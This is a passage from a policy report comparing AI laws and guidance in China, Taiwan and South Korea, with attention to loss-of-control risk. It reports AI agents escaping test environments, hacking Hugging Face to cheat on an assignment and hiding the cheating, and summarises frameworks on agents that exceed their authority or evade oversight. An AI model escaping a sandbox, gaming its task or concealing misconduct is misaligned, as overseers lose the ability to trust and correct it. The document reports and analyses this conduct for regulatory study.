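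Article 77 of the Chinese scholars' draft goes further than any of the enacted East Asian laws. Developers of general-purpose AI would have to ensure its safety "through value alignment and other technical means", test it regularly in light of its capabilities, and report the results. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields. This would probably include today's leading chatbots. The draft would make alignment a legal duty for companies, whereas Japan's parliamentary committees only asked their government to promote alignment research. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment, so in practice a regulator could probably enforce only the testing and reporting.

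For serious violations, Article 82 would allow fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and officials could close the business. The 50 million yuan figure is about 350 times South Korea's maximum fine. Managers could face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan and a temporary ban from senior posts.

The exclusions in Article 95 undo much of this. The law would not apply to scientific research or to free and open-source AI, and the Central Military Commission would make separate rules for military AI. The research exclusion leaves much the same gap as the one in the EU act. The open-source exclusion is probably worse, because many leading Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and modify them. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reported that in August 2026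 one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If "free and open-source AI" includes open-weight models, Article 77 would not cover Kimi K3.

A rival draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the *Model AI Law*, reached its second version in April 2024. The two drafts differ in three respects that bear on extreme risk:

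| Subject | Zhang and colleagues | *Model AI Law* |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Supervision and audit mechanisms | A principle that people can always supervise and control AI |
| Most dangerous systems | Registration, yearly assessments and inspections of critical AI | A permit for developing or providing anything on a "negative list" |
| General-purpose AI | Value alignment and regular testing | Extra duties for developers of foundation models |

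The academy's permit is better for preventing an accident in the laboratory because officials could refuse it before development began, but its value would depend entirely on what they put on the list. Zhang and colleagues would let developers begin without a permit in most cases, though they did specify a technical goal for the finished model.

Zhang and colleagues' draft belongs at level 3. It refers to life, safety and national security, and it calls for "value alignment", a remedy for loss of control, without mentioning loss of control itself. The draft also calls for "independent controllability" in key technologies, but in Chinese policy this phrase normally means that China should not depend on foreign suppliers, and it has little to do with human control over machines.

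### Loss of control in official guidance

The Chinese government's guidance is much blunter than the scholars' draft. In September 2024 a group working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published an AI safety governance framework. According to the Straits Times article, the group warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. It said nobody could rule this out.

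Version 2.0 followed a year later. It added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing these things, and it adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a later commentary on the Chinese regulator's website, an expert explained that the principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. This is level 1 language, though it appears in a commentary.

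The framework is non-binding guidance. China's lawmakers used much milder words when they amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) described the new provisions as concerning the "safe and sound development of AI".

| Chinese text | Status | Wording | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, September 2024 | guidance | AI may compete with humans for control | 2 |
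| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | guidance | "preventing loss of control" | 2 |
| Expert interpretation of version 2.0 | commentary | risks to human survival and development | 1 |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, October 2025 | statute | safe development of AI | 3 |
| Rules on AI agents, May 2026 | joint guidelines | "operational loss of control" | 2 |
| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | speech | AI should "always remain under human control" | 2 |

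Chinese officials seem to take loss of control seriously. The regulator described the danger in detail two years before the alarm of 2026, when it was under little pressure to do so. The second version made the scenario more specific, although officials could easily have dropped it if they thought the idea absurd. Still, the table gives some reason to suspect that Beijing discusses the danger only where doing so has no consequences, since a warning in a framework costs companies nothing and helps China look responsible abroad.

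The wording also differs because legislators have to write duties that inspectors can check and courts can apply, possibly for decades, and "prevent AI from seeking power" is not yet such a duty. Experts can revise a framework every year, so they can include a danger that may never arise. The EU similarly put control problems in a recital and left the binding definition of systemic risk more general.

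Readers can therefore infer little about Chinese lawmakers' beliefs from the mild wording of the Cybersecurity Law, or about Chinese companies' conduct from the strong wording of the framework. It is more informative to check whether anyone has turned the warning into specific tasks. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are a modest step in that direction. The cyberspace regulator and other bodies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and said that users should keep the final say over its decisions. These are functions that developers can build and officials can test. The Straits Times also notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

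### How far official drafting has come

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped the item in 2025, as Zhang pointed out in a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs (2025). Chambers describes a shift from a single comprehensive law towards legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, alongside narrower rules such as the December 2025 draft measures on chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users.

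The idea returned in March 2026, when Zhao Leji, the head of the national legislature's standing committee, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May the State Council's yearly plan called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The standing committee's plan of the same day was more cautious and set no deadline. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes it as saying that the bodies concerned should continue research and drafting, and that the committee would schedule a debate "depending on circumstances".

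The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, has since been the most eager for an AI law. Its spokesman said on 31 July that it would speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang compared the planned body of AI law to the beams and pillars of a house, with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. This plan closely resembles the East Asian idea of a basic law. Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which could in principle cover development as well as use.

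However, no official draft seems to be public, and China had no general AI law when Wang spoke. The standing committee ended its session three days later, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest lawsuits and the Antarctic, a revised water law and amendments to fifteen other laws. The only AI item was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

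### Why China has preferred narrower rules

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave Legal Daily the fullest case for waiting. Zhi argued that China has had good results from small, quick rules on specific problems such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. In Zhi's view, AI in a hospital has little in common with AI in a car, so a law covering both would end up as empty principles. Court cases and local experiments could meanwhile show what a national law should contain. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) carried an English version of the argument.

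Zhi's criticism applies to much of Japan's original act. China can also wait more easily than most countries, because its regulators already have laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and ministries can add rules quickly. Seven departments issued the rules on generative AI in 2023 without a new statute. But these rules rank below statutes, and Zhi would eventually move the requirements on algorithm registration and safety assessment into higher-ranking law to give them more authority.

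China's Supreme People's Court filled some of the gap on 7 September 2026 with 24 points of guidance on AI disputes. The Beijing News' *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) explains that judges can't refuse a case on the grounds that no AI law exists, and that the court tied a company's liability to how far the company could control the risk. Such liability is sensible for defamation or a faulty car but, like the after-the-fact guidance in Japan's act, it comes too late for an irreversible accident.

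Several experts who spoke to Procuratorate Daily for *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) raised a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. Waiting for experience is reasonable when early mistakes are small, but for loss of control it relies on the first serious mistake being small too.

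Economic ambition is another reason, and Chinese scholars say so openly. Zhi wants the law to put innovation first. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads a digital law institute at Zhejiang University, goes further, arguing in *中國人工智能立法* (2026) that "risk anxiety" should not lead China's AI legislation. Sun distinguishes what an AI system can do from how well it understands and judges, and thinks most danger arises when these abilities don't match the task. For example, a system that acts skilfully but judges badly is fairly harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital. Sun therefore argues that the law should match its rules to the system's stage of development as well as its use.

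This is a useful correction to laws that classify AI only by use. Sun applies the point to the EU act, which he thinks may regulate immature systems too heavily and highly autonomous ones too lightly. A system with great abilities and poor judgment is also roughly what many people who worry about loss of control fear.

Sun's argument against anxiety is less convincing. He says that people imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, although several risks are much less likely to occur together than separately. That is correct as probability theory, but a regulator usually needs to know the chance that at least one of them occurs. Suppose there are five independent risks, each with a 10% chance. The chance of all five is

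0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000,

while the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If one of the five is human extinction, it doesn't need the other four to happen as well.

Sun's institute was one of four bodies behind a new experts' draft that Zhejiang University published in October 2026. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), the drafters wanted to settle whether companies may train models on an illustrator's work without permission, who is liable for a chatbot's errors, and how victims of face-swapped videos can prove their case. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. A start-up with an illustration tool would welcome fewer procedures, but the case for checks before launch is much stronger for the most powerful models.

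## Taiwan's AI Basic Act and its risk framework, 2023 to 2026

Law scholars in Taiwan, like those in China, wrote a draft AI statute with detailed duties for companies. The AI Basic Act that Taiwan's legislature passed on 23 December 2025 left out almost all of these duties. Nearly all of its 20 articles are addressed to the government, and the act leaves the rules for companies to each industry's regulator. In July 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs published a risk framework for those regulators. Unlike the act, the framework mentions AI getting out of control.

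### From 24 articles to 20

The first AI bill reached the legislature in May 2019, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (Chang, 2026), an article by a copyright scholar. The Taiwan People's Party, a small opposition party, followed with its own in September 2022.

*人工智慧基本法草案* (2023), a draft by legal scholars in a Taiwanese law journal, was the most demanding version. It would have required AI developers and providers to file technical documents with a regulator before launch and to publish them. If an assessment found risks, they would also have needed a safety monitoring plan. For high-risk AI, they would have needed the regulator to approve the plan before they could proceed, and they would have had to report regularly on safety after launch.

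Article 19 of the scholars' draft would also have required them to report any serious harm to life, liberty or property immediately, including harm that occurred during development. The scholars took this duty from food safety law, which requires food companies to report products that may be dangerous. Both rules applied during development, a stage that Japan's planned duties may not cover. But the draft had no penalties, and the reporting duty covered only accidents that had already done serious harm.

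The National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body for science policy, took a different approach in the draft act it released in July 2024. TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024) describes 18 articles that mostly instruct the government, for example to support research, offer tax breaks, classify risks and set up rules on labelling and compensation. The public had until 13 September to comment.

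In February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to the digital ministry, which was already responsible for AI risk management and data governance. The cabinet adopted the ministry's version on 28 August. Mondaq (2025) calls this a slightly revised version of the science council's draft and reports that the cabinet planned to give the digital ministry a coordinating role instead of creating a new agency.

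| Version | Date | Articles | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars' draft | September 2023 | 24 | digital ministry |
| Science council's draft | July 2024 | 18 | digital ministry for the risk framework |
| Cabinet bill | August 2025 | 17 | none named; digital ministry to coordinate |
| Act | December 2025 | 20 | science council; digital ministry for the risk framework |

Legislators then changed the bill. TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025) credits Ko Ju-chun, of the opposition Kuomintang, with leading the effort. According to Chang, the cabinet's version named no lead authority, as is usual for a Taiwanese basic law, but legislators insisted on naming the science council. They also added a national strategy committee. The cabinet had argued that existing meetings between ministries could deal with any AI emergency.

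They also made the science council the body that regulators consult about how to interpret AI rules until new ones are ready. The cabinet's bill had given that role to the digital ministry, according to *Executive Yuan Releases its Version of Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* (Tseng and Cheng, 2025).

Responsibility is split awkwardly between two agencies. The science council is the central authority and staffs the strategy committee, but the digital ministry writes the risk framework, supplies testing tools and helps decide which products are high-risk. Chuang and Kuo, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, asked which of the two should manage the detailed rules. The split may matter little for medical software, which the health ministry regulates anyway, but it matters more for dangers that aren't specific to one industry.

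### What the articles require

President Lai Ching-te promulgated the act on 14 January 2026, and it took effect without a transition period. Article 1 lists about ten aims, including a "smart nation", basic rights, quality of life, national cultural values and international competitiveness. A list this broad gives courts and officials little help when two aims conflict.

Article 3 defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a film recommender and the most capable model. The act has no separate class for the most capable models and no threshold for training compute, so it contains nothing like the risk-management duty in South Korea's Article 32.

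The seven principles in Article 4 apply to the government when it promotes AI:

- **Sustainable development and well-being:** social fairness, care for the environment, and training to help people adapt.
- **Human autonomy:** respect for basic rights and cultural values, and AI that allows human oversight.
- **Privacy and data governance:** collecting as little personal data as possible while opening up data that isn't sensitive.
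- **Security and safety:** protection against threats and attacks, and systems that are robust and safe.
- **Transparency and explainability:** suitable disclosure or labelling of what AI produces.
- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** avoiding biased algorithms as far as possible.
- **Accountability:** responsibility both inside an organisation and towards society.

Under Article 5, the government should prevent uses of AI that break the law by harming people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, or by damaging social order, national security or the environment. The article also lists bias, discrimination, false advertising, misinformation and fakery.

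Under Article 6, the premier chairs the strategy committee, which includes scholars, civil groups, companies, ministers and the heads of local governments. The committee writes national guidelines for AI development and must meet at least once a year, as well as when there is a sudden emergency or major incident. A minimum of one regular meeting a year is very low for a technology that changes every month, but the emergency clause does establish who should meet if something goes badly wrong.

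Articles 7 to 15 cover education, budgets, subsidies, test environments, international cooperation, data and employment. They mostly set policy goals rather than create enforceable rights. Article 15, for example, requires the government to help people who lose their jobs to AI find work suited to their abilities, but doesn't entitle them to any particular service. Article 10 is a little firmer, since it requires an annual public report on what the spending has achieved.

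Article 17 of the Act requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses of AI, and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. It exempts research before practical use, but not tests in real-world conditions. The article would therefore cover an agent that attacks other companies' computers during such a test. It is less clear whether it would cover an agent that escaped from a closed laboratory test, because the developer never intended to test it in the real world.

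Sixteen of the 20 articles in the official text from Taiwan's presidential office, Articles 4 to 19, give the government or its agencies a task or a principle to follow. The other four state the purpose, assign authority, define AI and set the starting date. The act contains no fines. The closest it comes to a duty on companies is Article 5's requirement that high-risk products carry clear cautions or warnings. The article doesn't specify who must attach them, but it is probably the company that sells the product.

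Chang therefore classes the act as "soft law" that binds only the government, and the South Korean and EU acts as "hard law". He considers the lack of defined rights a bigger flaw than the lack of penalties, because the act mostly declares policies and doesn't specify what people can demand when AI affects them. This seems right for ordinary harms, since a person with a clear right can go to court even if no official acts.

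### Article 16 and the July 2026 framework

Article 16 is the main way the act turns principles into rules. The digital ministry must first create a risk classification framework that draws on international standards. Each sector's regulator then uses the framework to write risk-based rules where they are needed, and helps its industry write voluntary codes. When an AI use involves one of the harms in Article 5, the regulator must restrict or prohibit that use "according to law".

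This phrase means a regulator's power must come from another statute. If no other law lets the transport ministry ban a piece of software, Article 16 does not let it do so either, and the ministry has to wait for the legislature to act.

The digital ministry sent a draft of its AI risk classification framework to the cabinet in March 2026 and released version 1.0 on 7 July as *人工智慧風險分類框架* (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026). It groups 20 types of risk under three headings. Eight are technical flaws, such as security holes, opaque decisions and dangerous capabilities. Six arise when people use a system, including overreliance, deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their authority. The last six are wider effects on society and the environment, including job losses, energy use, and a race between companies or countries that leads them to release systems before testing them properly.

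Regulators describe each AI use, identify the relevant risks, assess how serious they are, and decide how to respond. In the third step, they class a use as high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. They must ignore existing laws and safeguards when they make this judgment, and they don't need evidence that any harm has occurred. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a dangerous system could be kept out of the high-risk class by a safeguard that later failed.

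The ministry was more cautious about bans. Under the act, a harm listed in Article 5 is enough to require a restriction or prohibition. The framework also requires that current technology be unable to manage or reduce the risk effectively. This condition is reasonable for a fault that a company can fix, but it will make bans rare, since a company can nearly always propose another filter. South Korean officials similarly narrowed a duty in their act by adding conditions in a decree.

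The ministry also tells regulators to consider what the country would lose by not adopting AI, and its form includes a question about whether each new safety measure might hold back innovation. Military AI is excluded. *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* (Tseng and Cheng, 2026) notes that the framework does not directly bind AI applications outside government.

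Regulators must fill in the form separately for every AI use in their sectors, so a ministry with 30 uses would have 600 combinations of use and risk to consider. They must then find and close the gaps in their own laws. The framework sets no deadline for this, but Article 18 of the act gives the government until January 2028, two years after the act took effect, to replace rules that conflict with it and write any that are missing. That deadline was about eighteen months away when the framework appeared. The cabinet can't guarantee it will be met, because new statutes need the legislature's approval.

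### A hospital agent in four steps

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI agent that reads patients' monitors and adjusts the pumps that deliver their drugs. The health ministry would regulate this use. It might apply the framework as follows:

1. **Describe the use.** Officials record what the agent does, which model it runs on, where its data comes from and whom it affects. The list of people includes the developer, the hospital, the nurses and the patients.
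2. **Identify risks.** They go through all 20 types and mark each "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They would probably mark "yes" for security holes, opaque decisions, privacy, wrong information, overreliance, cyberattacks and agents exceeding their authority. Damage to artists' livelihoods is not applicable.
3. **Assess the harm.** The ministry's table of examples includes a medical agent that drifts from its instructions and carries out commands that endanger people. This is very close to the case in question, so the use is high-risk. It remains high-risk even if every pump has a mechanical limit on the dose.
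4. **Respond.** Only now do officials count the mechanical limit and the existing law on medical devices. They rate the protection as sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent. If it is partial, they might require an outside audit, detailed logs and approval before the hospital switches the agent on. Because the use is high-risk, they must also require warnings and settle who pays if a patient is harmed.

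At the end of this process, the hospital has no new duty until the health ministry writes a rule under the medical device law or another statute that gives the ministry the power to do so. The ministry could write a strict rule or a weak one. If it judges the existing protection sufficient, it could write no rule beyond the warnings and the arrangements for liability.

The procedure suits the hospital agent fairly well, because a ministry that understands hospitals is responsible for it. It would work badly for a very capable unreleased model. Such a model has no particular use, so it does not clearly belong to any sector, and no regulator is clearly required to fill in the form. When the health ministry examines the model, it will see only the hospital's version. The digital ministry could, and probably should, take charge of general-purpose models, but neither the act nor the framework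 assigns it that job.

### The charge that the draft had no foundation

*The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, by the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, criticised the science council's draft for listing seven principles without specifying how to carry them out. The association pointed out that the judiciary was already using AI to draft criminal rulings and the justice ministry was using it to predict reoffending, while the health insurance administration planned to work with Google to assess diabetes risk. The draft set no procedures for agencies developing or using AI in such sensitive areas.

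The final act addresses part of this criticism. Article 19 requires every public body that uses AI to assess the risks, plan a response, and adopt either usage rules or internal controls. In spring 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) was preparing a model set of controls and a risk checklist for agencies. The risk framework also gives regulators the instructions that the association had found missing, although these instructions concern the sectors that the regulators oversee.

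The association objected most strongly to Article 5 of the science council's draft, which required officials to interpret other laws so as not to hinder new technology. The association feared that this could put the AI act above the laws on personal data, finance and medical devices, and so take away protections people already had.

According to Chang, legislators added a clause to the cabinet's bill, now in Article 11, that gives priority to promoting new technology and services when rules conflict, provided that the result respects the seven principles. As written, the clause is at least as favourable to technology as the wording the association opposed. Chang doubts that it can do much harm, because Taiwan's general statute on legislation gives a specific law priority over a general one, and the basic act is the general one. If he is right, the privacy law still applies in full. But an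 official who wants to approve a product quickly can now cite the clause in support.

The association had also asked about accountability, remedies and assessments of effects on basic rights. Under Article 17, the government is to write rules on liability and compensation, but victims can't use them until it does. The act does not require companies to assess effects on rights, and the only general assessments so far came from a supplementary resolution.

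When the legislature passed the act, it asked the digital ministry and other bodies to assess AI's effects on children, human rights and gender within three months. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI Impact Assessment* gives its publication date as 22 March 2026, one day before the deadline. By contrast, the Japanese committees' request for alignment research had no visible effect on either of Japan's plans. Taiwan's legislators specified the reports they wanted, a deadline and the ministries responsible, which probably helped, although three reports are much easier to produce than a research programme.

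The human rights assessment (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026) used 38 completed questionnaires in which experts and government bodies scored 18 situations from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The ministry multiplied the two scores. AI that makes cyberattacks easier ranked first at 19.11 out of 25, followed by illegal or harmful content (18.96) and deepfakes (18.60).

The ministry acknowledged that it had little time for this exercise and mostly asked experts instead of the people whom AI decisions affect. It also warned readers not to treat the scores as objective measurements. A permanent system of assessments is still under discussion, so the association's criticism remains fair on this point. Taiwan's law now has institutions and procedures to carry out its principles, but most of the protections for individuals have yet to be written.

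### Loss of control, survival and a minister's signature

The act belongs at level 3 on the scale of explicitness. Article 5 mentions life and national security, but no article mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. The closest provision is Article 4's requirement that AI should allow human oversight. The drafters put it beside personality rights and democratic values, which suggests they were thinking more of unfair decisions than of a system that people could not stop.

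The risk framework reaches level 2. Its entry on dangerous capabilities describes AI that can deceive, manipulate, obtain resources by itself or develop new abilities. The ministry warns that such a system could cause large-scale damage that is hard to foresee if people misuse it or it gets out of control. A neighbouring entry covers the alignment problem, though the ministry does not use the term. It describes systems whose goals depart from what their developers intended and whose behaviour is hard to correct.

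The entry on AI agents is more concrete. An agent might gradually depart from its instructions and gain access to systems it has no permission to use. Several agents might also trigger one another and start a chain reaction that people can't stop in time. This type of risk was not among the 18 in the questionnaire that experts filled in for the ministry's impact assessments in January and February 2026.

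China's safety framework describes the same danger in stronger terms, but it is voluntary guidance. Taiwan's regulators have to follow their framework when they write rules under Article 16, which makes the words "out of control" part of an official procedure. The effect is limited because a regulator can decide that the risk doesn't apply to any use in its sector.

The worst outcomes among the ministry's examples also fall far short of human extinction. Its examples for dangerous capabilities include industrial accidents, help with obtaining controlled substances, paralysis of the national payment system, and large-scale unrest or a regional conflict. A regional conflict would be especially grave for Taiwan, but it might at most threaten national survival rather than the survival of humankind.

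In the questionnaire for the impact assessments, the description of AI whose goals conflict with human values went further and included the risk that highly autonomous systems might strengthen themselves and escape human control. But the situation the experts scored for human rights under this heading was an algorithm that pursues targets such as faster screening or more precise recommendations. It ranked twelfth, with a score of 15.20. The low rank doesn't show how seriously the experts take loss of control, because nobody asked them to score it.

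The next item, which ranked thirteenth, did include AI that deceives people or evades oversight, but it combined these with manipulation and help with cyberattacks. The ministry's commentary describes it as one of the few situations whose impact exceeded its likelihood, but the ministry's own table gives 3.67 for impact and 4.14 for likelihood. This looks like an editing mistake and is another reason not to rely much on the ranking.

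Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister from August 2022 to May 2024, had been much more direct. Tang signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction and recalled in an undated remark doing so "along with around 300 people". Roose counted more than 350 signatories when the statement came out, so Tang was probably among the first to sign and in office at the time.

Tang's explanation was milder than the statement. Tang compared "the abuses of AI" with pandemics and nuclear proliferation, and put all three at a similar level of risk, below climate change. "Abuses" suggests people using AI to do harm, a different danger from a system that escapes its developers' control. Tang did not say in this remark how likely extinction was or what the government should do about it.

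Tang's signature seems to have had little influence on the law. The scholars' draft of September 2023 would have put Tang's ministry in charge of AI, but it doesn't mention extinction either. Tang left office two months before the science council published its draft and nine months before the ministry took over the bill. By the time the ministry wrote about systems getting out of control, two years had passed and AI agents were in wide use, so the agents' recent behaviour is at least as likely an explanation as Tang's views.

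The ministry has promised to review its list of risks regularly and to add, change or remove entries as research and international standards develop. It could therefore add a threat to human survival without going back to the legislature. The new entry would have little effect without a regulator responsible for models that belong to no particular sector.

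## The superintelligence alarm of 2026 and the response in law

Taiwan's digital ministry published its warning about AI agents that exceed their authority on 7 July 2026. That month, agents built by OpenAI exceeded theirs in roughly the way the ministry had described. By mid-September, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for slower development, and legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. None of these bills had become law by early December.

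South Korea already had a basic law, and its government preferred to amend that law and others like it. Its science minister said the country could not risk slowing down.

### What raised the alarm

During a safety exercise in July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to help them finish their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The Korea Herald's *AI acceleration* (2026) notes that nobody had told them to attack anyone.

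The agents' cheating on the test was a loss of control in the ordinary sense of the term, though far less serious than an attempt to wipe out humanity. The concealment is the most worrying part, because people can correct a system much more easily when it misbehaves openly.

Most of the public warnings came in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned on social media about the speed of development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he cited the July attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

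Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend and asked governments to help with international coordination. Earlier that month he had admitted that his company had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", as Common Dreams reported. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed more caution.

Amodei's forecast describes a catastrophe that humanity would survive. Some employees expected worse. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

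There are reasons to be wary of executives who ask for regulation. The Korea Herald mentions critics who think strict rules would help the largest laboratories by raising costs for smaller and open-source competitors. President Trump suspected the opposite, asking when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. The two suspicions are hard to reconcile, but either would be a reason not to let the companies write the rules alone. The July attack is better evidence of danger than any of the essays because it doesn't depend on the motives of the people describing it.

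### Nine amendment bills in South Korea

South Korean legislators began proposing changes to the AI Basic Act before the attack. In the Korean news report *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, about six months after the act took effect. Three of them concern security or control.

Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues introduced the first of these on 25 June. Companies would have to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance, and manage the risk of security failures and malfunctions when they connect the agent to outside systems. An inspector could fairly easily check whether a company has a list of what its agent may do. Such a list would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI's agents apparently identified what their supervisors wanted and did something else. But a written limit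 at least gives a regulator something definite to compare an agent's behaviour with.

On 3 August Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine others proposed letting the state designate and manage "high-risk" models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argued that the act contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and has no adequate system for dangerous models. That is a little unfair, because the act already requires developers of the largest models to manage risks, but designation would have an advantage. Officials would decide which models are covered, whereas under the existing duty a company first judges for itself whether the rules apply. Officials might also be able to designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. They would need to know about the model first, so the power to designate would have to come with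 a reporting duty that applies early.

A third bill, from Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party, would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using an AI system, to control the system's access to their computers and to prevent leaks of public data.

The other bills mostly deal with ordinary business and social questions. One would add to the act the principle that developers can train AI on non-personal data. Another would drop the labelling duty where AI has only corrected colours or filled in a background. A third would split that duty between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and companies that offer services to users, who would add visible ones. Legislators also wanted to classify AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact and to add children to the groups the government must protect.

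None of the nine bills had passed by 7 August. Two were still open for public comment and seven were before the Assembly's science committee. As 안 describes them, the three security bills stay at level 3 on the scale of explicitness because they cover national security, public safety, malfunctions and leaks.

### Why South Korea chose not to slow down

In mid-September, Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister and a deputy prime minister, answered the American calls for a slowdown. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*, which relays a report by the Korean agency Yonhap, Bae wrote on social media that a country already in the lead can adjust its speed, but one still catching up is in a completely different position. He said that if South Korea could not build models close to human intelligence, the gap would spread from technology to industry and national security.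 He also advised caution about limitless acceleration and said the country should work on safety.

This argument concerns the survival of a country rather than of humankind. The Korea Herald made much the same case at greater length in an editorial of 16 September. The editorial took the danger seriously but compared the race between the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both slow down but neither will do so alone. It argued that AI would be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, because developers can update software quickly and inspectors would need access that companies and governments are unlikely to give. It also argued that slowing down alone would only make South Korea dependent on others.

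Bae and the editors are right that a pause by South Korean companies would do little for the world while the most capable models come from elsewhere. But their argument concerns only the speed of South Korea's own developers. It gives no reason to be lenient with the American companies whose models South Koreans use. A duty to report escaped agents would also do little to slow a country that is trying to catch up. The Korea Herald partly accepts this, since it wants governments to set enforceable rules and to cooperate first on testing, incident reports and verification.

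A country in any position can find a reason of this kind not to slow down. South Korea won't slow down, because it is behind, and Trump would not let the United States slow down, because China might overtake it. So either one country must be willing to accept a limit before the others do, or all of them must accept it together.

By October the South Korean government was planning to speed up AI development. *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Bae told legislators on 6 October that American ambitions were several times greater than South Korea's first targets. Bae gave this as one reason for a new state-backed project to build a frontier model. The United States had just ordered its agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", but an official at Bae's ministry said the ministry had not considered doing the same.

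### The framework of November and the superintelligence task force

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, the council at the centre of the Basic Act, adopted a framework for all future AI legislation. It had a practical reason for doing so. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports the committee's count of 477 bills mentioning AI in the roughly 29 months since the current Assembly opened, compared with 170 in the whole four years of the previous one. That is a rise from about 3.5 a month to more than 16. (A new bill is therefore weak evidence that South Korea is about to do anything.)

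The framework's main rule is that ministries should amend the Basic Act or another existing law, or revise a decree, before they propose a separate statute. It allows two exceptions. The first is defence and national security, which fall outside the Basic Act. The committee will give priority to considering a separate law for them, a possibility a science minister mentioned nearly two years earlier. The second covers cases where speed matters for industry, such as AI data centres.

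For companies, the committee wants to clarify existing standards instead of adding duties. It promises rapid legislation if AI misuse starts to endanger people's lives, bodies or basic rights in practice and existing laws can't deal with it. Ministries will use the framework to check their own bills, and the committee will monitor how well they follow it.

A basic law is meant for this kind of coordination, which is useful when several ministries might otherwise write overlapping rules for the same company. The two security amendments that apply to companies and models fit the framework in form, since they would change the Basic Act, but the framework discourages new duties, which counts against them.

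The promise of rapid legislation is much less reassuring for extreme risks. It covers only misuse, and nobody misused OpenAI's agents in July. The committee would also wait until the danger had become real, and Japan's original act has the same weakness. The committee could fix both problems with a few words, by adding loss of control as a ground for legislation and accepting test results as evidence.

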